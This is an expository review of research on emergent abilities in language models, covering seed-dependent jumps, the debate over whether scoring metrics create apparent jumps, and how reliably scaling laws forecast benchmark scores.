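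Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, only one of which handled the longer numbers. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually.

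The chance of success also made a real jump, but earlier. Highly successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, when the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The networks had to be larger before most runs succeeded, so someone with a single run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

The strict scoring counted an answer as correct only if every digit was correct. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so the strict scoring did not cause them.

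Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers took the half-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They ran 80 random seeds for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the data were exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent, some runs still scored near zero, while others reached 25 per cent, the level of guessing, or better. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around that level or higher.

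The runs also split into clusters when measured by their loss on the exam answers, but the distribution of their average training loss had a single smooth peak.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached the guessing level with the 10 per cent mixture. Size alone may not explain this, because the larger model also went over its data five times and the smaller one only twice. In most of these runs, the model learned an answer format, which the original model had known before the reset.

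A third experiment shows that a model can fail even when it has enough capacity. Small transformers had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"), while a simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary. The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The larger networks applied one rule more consistently, and the seed influenced which one.

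### Attention patterns in Pythia

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied training time, model size and chance together in models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 143,000 training steps per run. One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. They counted a model as having learned the task once the correct token was its most probable prediction.

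In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps (0.7 per cent of the run) apart. Probability is a continuous measure, so a pass-or-fail threshold did not create the jump.

The timing varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. This suggests how a sharp jump during training can occur alongside a gradual change across model sizes. If learning happens at a random moment that gradually comes earlier as models grow, the share of runs that succeed before step 143,000 also rises gradually. Some of the failed runs might have needed more training.

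Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what changes in the model during the jump. An attention pattern specifies how much each position in a text draws on every other position. They copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, for the 16 heads where this helped most. This closed most of the performance gap, so the earlier model could already do much of the rest of the computation. For the number string, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. The same method worked for repeating a word from the context, continuing a numbered list and identifying the recipient in a sentence about two people.

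The transplant helps the earlier model a lot, since the copied patterns come from the same prompt and can show where the answer is. Experiments on artificial tasks, where the right pattern is known in advance, also support the explanation. Longer sequences led to longer plateaus before any learning began. With 512 cells in each state of a simulated grid, a transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right positions, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. More attention heads also sped up learning, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately.

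The Pythia results partly address the objection to toy tasks, because some abilities appeared abruptly even though nobody designed the training text to consist of separate skills. Having ten seeds also helps with Michaud and colleagues' worry about noise. The jumps over training time look real, but a sharp drop at one model size may be partly luck when there is only one run per size.

These results do not show that models learn most of what they know about text this way. Baherwani and colleagues chose four elementary tasks that all depend on finding something earlier in the text, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. Each result also concerns a single prompt. When the researchers tried several prompts for the same task, models learned to answer them at different times. Scores on a benchmark with hundreds of questions could therefore rise gradually during training, even if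 a model learned to answer each question suddenly.

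## Emergent abilities and the charge that the metric creates them

The probability of a single token is a continuous measure, and in the Pythia models it jumped during training. Most claims about sudden abilities rest instead on benchmark scores, which can jump merely because of the rule for scoring the model's outputs. Since 2023, researchers have argued about how many of the reported jumps arose this way.

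The claims go back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Wei and colleagues say that extrapolating from the smaller models therefore could not have predicted the ability. They also call the pattern a phase transition, meaning a large change in behaviour that studying smaller systems would not have revealed. Their definition doesn't require the change to become sharper as the system grows, as the term in physics does.

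### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues collected results that others had published, mainly for five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training. On eight such tasks, scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. Some techniques for getting better answers behaved similarly and helped only large models. A selection:

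| Ability | Family | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
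| Benefiting from written-out steps in word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The word-meaning test is an example of scale having a surprising effect. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, and PaLM scored above chance.

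These figures predate GPT-4, which by Ord's estimate took about eight times as much compute as the largest model in the table. The threshold for an ability can also vary between models, as Wei and colleagues say. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better with less compute. Better training data may explain this. Meta's LLaMA later beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with only 13 billion parameters.

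The thresholds are also imprecise because each family contained only a few models. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations scored at chance level and those trained with 3 × 10²³ or more scored above it, so the rise could have begun anywhere in that thirtyfold range.

### From smooth tokens to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered a different explanation. (Schaeffer later led the study of Chinchilla's parameter counts.) They treat sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities, and argue that the choice of metric can produce both. The argument has two premises:

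1. As models grow, the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly, so the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly.
2. The benchmark turns these probabilities into a score by a rule that is nonlinear or discontinuous. Exact match gives credit only if every token is right. Multiple-choice scoring gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

It follows that the score can rise sharply when nothing sharp has happened to the probabilities. For exact match, suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An answer of L tokens is then entirely correct with probability

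p^L

For ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.02 points to the score when accuracy is 0.50 and about 4 points when it is 0.90. Someone who sees only the last column would say that the model couldn't do the task at first and then learned it quickly.

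The formula helps explain one of the best-known examples, three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes accuracies of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, the accuracies per digit are the cube roots of these figures, or 22, 43 and 93 per cent, which look much less like a jump.

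It still leaves something to explain. To illustrate their argument, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss per token fall as a power of model size. With slightly different symbols, the chance of a correct answer is then

exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

where N is the number of parameters, a is the exponent and c is a constant. Making the answer ten times longer has the same effect as multiplying c by 10^(1/a). So on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it any steeper. With a at 0.5, going from 10 to 90 per cent accuracy takes a 480-fold increase in size, whether the answer has one token or ten. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, which makes the later rise look sudden, but how fast it rises depends on the exponent.

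The exponent for GPT-3's additions must have been large. If accuracy equals the probability of the whole answer, the loss over the answer is the negative logarithm of accuracy, and it fell from 4.6 nats at 6 billion parameters to 0.22 at 175 billion, a factor of about 21 for a 29-fold increase in size. In Chinchilla's formula, the same increase would cut the term for limited model size by a factor of only about 3. The estimate is rough because it relies on three rounded scores, but it suggests that the models improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. Even if the improvement was perfectly smooth, the scaling law for text would not have predicted its speed.

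Multiple-choice scoring needs a separate argument. Each question has a threshold for a correct answer, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the score as the probability that an underlying continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. Suppose this quantity rises by an average of one unit with every tenfold increase in scale and follows a bell curve across questions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the score rises from 10 to 90 per cent as scale roughly triples. With a standard deviation of 1, the same rise takes a 370-fold increase in scale. A threshold therefore produces a jump in the benchmark score only if most questions become answerable at about the same scale, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why they would.

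### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size.

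"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that small test sets made weak models look incapable. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each question correctly has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence about arithmetic but weaker evidence that the curves are smooth, since there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

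The second test used published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had labelled by hand as emergent were scored by exact match or multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, which matters because that share would mean little if nearly all tests used those two metrics.

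The count of five depends on an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the median change between neighbouring models. This score can be low even when there is an obvious jump. Suppose four models get 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The changes between neighbours are 5, 10 and 70 points. The total change is 85 points and the median is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues' chart of these scores runs to 600. With so few models, long flat stretches raise the score more than steep rises do.

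They could also rescore individual tasks for the LaMDA family. When they replaced multiple-choice scoring with the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One type of network compresses a photograph and then reconstructs it, and its error falls smoothly as the network grows. When they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if the error was below a chosen cut-off, the success rate rose suddenly. They got a similar effect by counting a network as successful only if it classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

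Schaeffer went further than the paper when speaking to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper claims only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly allows that language models may have other emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that exact-match scoring might hide steady progress. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answer improved even among models that scored near chance. But they thought the metric was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

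### When only a complete answer is useful

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the new metrics fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reason is that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people need. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and edit distance treats an error in the thousands digit the same as one in the units digit. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, base their analysis on a continuous score but convert the results back to accuracy, because that is what people usually care about.

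The effect is larger for long tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right almost never succeeds. A model that gets 99.9 per cent right succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one that gets 99.99 per cent right succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The system goes from useless to reliable while its accuracy per step rises by less than a percentage point. The jump comes from the metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, but it is also a real change in what the system is good for.

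But the scale at which this happens depends on how people use the model. If a program can check the answers and the model can try ten times, a 35 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, as long as the attempts are independent. A translator who edits a rough draft may prefer a metric that gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and knew of no study of whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

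In a 2025 survey, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*) ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves gradually under a finer metric. The 2022 definition leaves this open because it depends on whether an ability is "present" without specifying how to measure presence.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead dispute the first premise, that progress on the task itself is smooth. Their paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plots test scores against pretraining loss rather than model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokeniser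 and nearly the same design, so their losses are comparable.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

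For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. They also argue that a continuous measure can improve without any gain in ability. Lower Brier scores are better. On a four-option exam, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model can identify the right answer, so only a score below 0.75 counts as ability. They read Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth-looking charts as showing that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, although this reading relies on an assumption about how those scores were scaled.

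The loss on the correct answer has the same weakness. Suppose a small model gives each of the four option letters a probability of 0.01 because it hasn't learned that the answer should be a letter, while a larger model gives each of them 0.25. The loss on the correct letter falls from 4.6 nats to 1.4, even though neither model favours the correct answer over the other options.

This suggests another explanation for the thresholds, which is that the models were learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained part of Qwen2.5. But the format can't be the whole reason, because the reading exam RACE has a similar format to MMLU and was one of the eight tests without a threshold. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder because it demands much more knowledge than answering questions about an article in the prompt.

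Their results are strong evidence that progress on an exam can begin late even when the loss on all text falls steadily. However, scores rose gradually rather than jumping once the loss fell below 2.2, a threshold specific to their data and tokeniser. They propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher pretraining loss and present at lower loss, and warn that larger scales may bring no new thresholds.

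Wu and Lo scored 56 models on each question with a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the correct option divided by the total for all the options. With this measure, the jump disappeared on a set of questions in Persian but remained on MMLU and arithmetic.

They then sorted the questions by how well the smaller models had done on them. On the hardest questions, performance first got worse with scale and then better. On the easiest, it improved, declined and improved again. The opposite trends roughly cancelled each other out, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the highest probabilities to wrong options, including the one that would be right without the word "doesn't", and the lowest to the correct one. So the average score can stay flat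 while performance on both groups changes, and a sharp rise may begin when one group stops getting worse.

By 2026, few researchers defended either extreme. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. Baherwani and colleagues' measurements of Pythia fit this view. But even a sharp change in a continuous metric need not come from a sharp change inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually came to behave like induction heads and together produced a sudden improvement. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

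### Prediction is a separate question

The essay *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the mirage argument as mainly about unpredictability. On this reading, an ability counts as emergent because nobody could predict it, so if a better metric makes it predictable, it was never emergent.

The weakness in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is that they chose edit distance when they could already see the results for every size of model. A forecaster has to choose the metric in advance, extrapolate it from small models, and then convert the result into the score that matters. Wei and colleagues tried a smoother measure on their six BIG-Bench tasks and reported that it did not let them predict where the jump would come.

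Converting accuracy per token back to accuracy on whole answers also magnifies errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts an accuracy per token of 0.95, give or take 0.02. The chance of getting a ten-token answer fully correct is then between 48 and 74 per cent. For 100 tokens, it is between 0.07 and 4.8 per cent, almost a 70-fold range. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is false. Their argument still gives forecasters reason to measure progress per token, use large test sets and expect long answers to lag behind short ones. Wu and Lo also try to find a signal before the rise, using separate trends for easy and hard questions.

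Györgyi's calculation for the binary perceptron shows that a sharp change can be predictable. A smooth improvement can still be surprising if nobody knows how fast it will be, which may have happened with GPT-3's arithmetic. The 2022 definition conflates sharpness with unpredictability because it rests on the inference that abilities missing from small models cannot be predicted from them. A model that gets half its tokens right will almost never get a ten-token answer entirely right, but its accuracy per token may still help to predict when larger models will.

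### Whether an ability is new in kind

Neither a sharp rise nor a failed forecast is enough to show whether a larger model has gained a new kind of ability. Krakauer and colleagues approach this question from complexity science, the study of how many interacting parts produce large-scale behaviour. In that field, emergence means that a system can be described in a new and much simpler way that still predicts what it will do. For example, fluid dynamics can predict how water flows using variables such as pressure, without the position and speed of every molecule.

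By this standard, an ability can be emergent without a jump, because the definition doesn't require the simpler description to become available suddenly. A jump also isn't enough to make an ability emergent. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when it is complete. Adding the final control loop raises its score from zero to full marks, but the programmer has built every part of it, and the jump doesn't create a new level of description.

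One paper lists five signs of emergence: a reorganisation as the system grows, a rapid change that brings a new organisation, compressed internal representations, a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of what was learned on one task to solve others. An emergent system should show at least some of them. Language models are a difficult case because training adjusts every parameter to fit a very rich body of text, so organisation that looks spontaneous may come from the text. Test scores therefore can't establish emergence, and researchers have to look inside the network.

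Krakauer and colleagues' main example is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. This single model appeared to form an internal picture of the board without any increase in scale. Later work suggested that the picture might instead be a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

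The network that learned addition modulo 113 may be a better example, since "it rotates angles" describes it far more simply than a list of its weights does. If this counts as emergence, most of it happened before the test score jumped.

Krakauer and colleagues found in 2025 that the evidence for emergent abilities with scale was incomplete. One would have to show that the ability is general, does not rely on memorised examples, and is absent in simpler models. Some researchers think that many apparently new abilities combine older ones, such as knowledge from training and skill at following the examples in a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds across different metrics, question sets and prompts, and if a mechanism explains it.

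This standard is demanding, and it concerns explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a model can write working malware needs to test it on that task, and doesn't need to settle whether the network has acquired a new level of description.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses another definition, under which emergent intelligence occurs only if a model's performance approaches a limit as data, model size and training steps all go to infinity. The paper treats scaling laws as rates of convergence to that limit. It derives conditions for the limit to exist and concludes that it exists for designs like GPT-2 but not for designs like GPT-1. Under this definition, emergence is a property of an architecture, not of a model of a particular size. A tiny network with GPT-2's design would qualify even if it failed every test in the 2022 study, because the existence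 of a limit does not determine what any finite model can do.

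## How well loss has predicted capability

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They usually forecast this from the model's expected loss, because a scaling law can predict the loss from smaller runs.

### From scale to loss to score

The forecast takes two steps. Researchers first fit a scaling law to small runs and extrapolate it to the loss of the large one. They then fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on a test, and read off the score at the forecast loss. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores stay near the level of guessing when the loss is high and level off near a ceiling when it is low:

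score = floor + range / (1 + e^(k × (loss − midpoint)))

Here k sets the steepness. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this method for Llama 3. Meta first predicted the loss on the correct answers to the test questions, not on general text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) adopts Meta's procedure, with a separate S-curve for each benchmark, and refits the curves to resampled data to estimate how uncertain the final forecast is.

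A small error in the loss can become a large error in the score. Suppose that on a four-option exam the floor is 25, the range is 70, the midpoint is 2.0 nats and k is 10 (invented numbers):

| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Score if the loss is off by 0.05 either way |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25.5 | 25.3 to 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 60.0 | 51.4 to 68.6 |
| 1.5 | 94.5 | 94.2 to 94.7 |

On the steep part of the curve, a 2.5 per cent error in the loss changes the score by almost 9 points. An error of that size is realistic, because the published Chinchilla formula and its refit differ by 0.05 nats at 10²⁴ operations.

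The steep part is also hard to locate. If all the small models have losses above 2.4, their true scores on this exam lie between 25 and 26.3. With 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so the small models' scores give almost no information about the midpoint or the steepness.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises this approach as too rigid and identifies two assumptions behind the curve, namely that average loss contains everything needed to predict the score on every task, and that the relationship has this particular S-shape. The first assumption fails when training methods differ. GPT-4o and o1, for example, had the same pretraining loss but quite different abilities. The assumption holds better for models that share their data and tokeniser, like those in which Du and colleagues found loss thresholds.

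### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

Developers' best-known forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. In the report's chart, the final loss appears very close to the curve, but the report gives no numerical error.

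OpenAI also forecast part of a capability test. HumanEval asks for short Python functions, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extrapolated the law

average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is compute and a and k are fitted constants. It registered the forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to measure a pass rate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The chart in the report covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI writes that four of the other groups did almost as well, and that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest.

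This is impressive, but the forecast was for the average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives much more weight to hard problems than the usual HumanEval score does. For two problems with pass rates of 1 and 90 per cent, the ordinary average is 45.5 per cent, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5 per cent. The fit also included only problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore could not forecast performance on problems that small models never solve, which matter most in the debate about emergence.

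The report also gives results for Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, a pattern known as inverse scaling. GPT-4 did much better than they did, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### The wrong answers on a multiple-choice test

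A model's pass rate on HumanEval depends only on how often it writes working code, but its score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identify this dependence on the wrong options as a major reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

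Multiple-choice scoring can be broken into steps. A model first gives the correct option a probability among all possible continuations. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model gets credit if the correct option has the highest probability. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.2 and 0.3. The larger model's loss on the correct option is 2.3 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong after the small model got it right.

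To measure how much each step weakens the correlation between score and training compute, Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from five families on twelve benchmarks. They calculated the correlation for each question across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the correct option's probability was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Rescaling the probability among the listed options reduced that share to about 40 per cent, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed similar patterns.

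The Brier score did hardly any better than the rescaled probability it is based on. This complicates the argument of the 2023 "mirage" paper, which had the same lead author and used the Brier score to make jumps disappear. A continuous metric can remove a jump from a chart and still be hard to extrapolate if it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to incorrect answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that shifts of probability among wrong options don't average out over a benchmark, because no natural opposite shift cancels their effect on accuracy. This seems a valid objection to calculating a benchmark score from the average probability of the correct answer. It is less convincing as a reason why benchmark scores must be erratic, because the correlations they report are for single questions, and an average over a thousand questions can rise smoothly even if many individual answers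 flip back and forth. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option for each question, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several powers of ten.

### Laws across many developers' models

Most model families have only a handful of sizes, too few to determine the shape of a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore pooled 77 public models from 21 families. Compute isn't comparable across families, because some developers get much more capability from the same amount. So the researchers summarised each model's scores on standard benchmarks in three numbers, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Within a family, the first number rose in a nearly straight line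 with the logarithm of compute. They then used an S-curve to relate the three numbers to the score on a new task.

They fitted the curves to 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested them on 30 models with more. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that because too many of the 47 models were already close to perfect. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, the forecasts for the stronger models were accurate, even though many of the fitted models scored little better than chance. With 77 models instead of five, the apparent jumps also looked like steep but smooth curves. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of AI agent tasks, using results from models that scored more than 10 points lower.

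Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up well in what is one of the few public tests of its kind. However, the formulas need the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so a developer can't use them before the model exists. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute as the predictor instead, the errors were much larger. They showed that abilities are strongly related to one another and that a supposedly emergent task need not be an exception, but not that one can predict performance on the task from a training budget.

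Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, do start from the budget, but they ask what score is attainable, not what score to expect. They gathered about 5,000 existing evaluations and ran more than 2,000 of their own. Many of these models are modified versions of the same base model, with further training by different people. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give:

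| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8 |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 53.9 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. If a curve is right, 98 per cent of the new models should score below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks, but further off on MATH and, to a lesser extent, IFEval. This measure is lenient, since a useless curve fixed at a score of 100 would also miss by only two points. On a second measure, which penalises curves that are too high, the S-curve's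 error was about a fifth lower than that of a constant that ignored compute. The test covered only the range of compute common to both periods, so it doesn't show whether the curves hold beyond that range.

Mathematics is a large exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Since model size was constant, better data and training methods must account for the change. Any single estimate of the mathematics performance attainable with a given amount of compute therefore soon goes out of date.

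### How often single tasks follow a regular curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to see how often task scores can be predicted from loss, the second step of a forecast. Performance followed a simple exponential function of the loss on 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to read, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

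The curve also depends on seemingly harmless choices, such as which validation text researchers use to compare the losses of models trained on different text. With ordinary web text, two training datasets appeared equally good for HellaSwag, the commonsense test. With computer code, one of them appeared much better. On a test of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which dataset looked better. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and another group had both used. Three showed different patterns in the two studies. One had no visible trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

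The 61 per cent figure concerns one family of curves, so it doesn't mean that 61 per cent of abilities are unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues class a steep S-curve as irregular, but Ruan and colleagues forecast several of those. Both sets of data also come from existing studies that could share biases. Still, the count shows that a developer can't assume a regular curve for a new task without checking.

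Krajewski and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by leaving out the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and related scores directly to compute:

score = e^(−A / C^α)

where A and α are fitted for each benchmark, and multiple-choice scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. This is the curve from the mirage argument, with compute in place of model size. On twelve benchmarks, fits to smaller runs predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The worst case was the word problems of GSM8K, at 5.6 points.

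In a comparison of methods, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the two-step method with an S-curve. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step magnifies. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because another table in the paper lists the direct law's average relative error over the twelve benchmarks as 4.7 per cent.

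These results are more consistent with the 39 per cent figure than they seem. Krajewski and colleagues used one carefully tuned recipe, chose popular benchmarks and excluded from the fits any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs from task to task. The recipe also matters a great deal, since scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance when they trained only on general web text.

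### What small experiments can show

Even predicting loss from scale is easy to get wrong with small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Whether this worked depended mainly on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations, but one appeared with 64 and was accurate with 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

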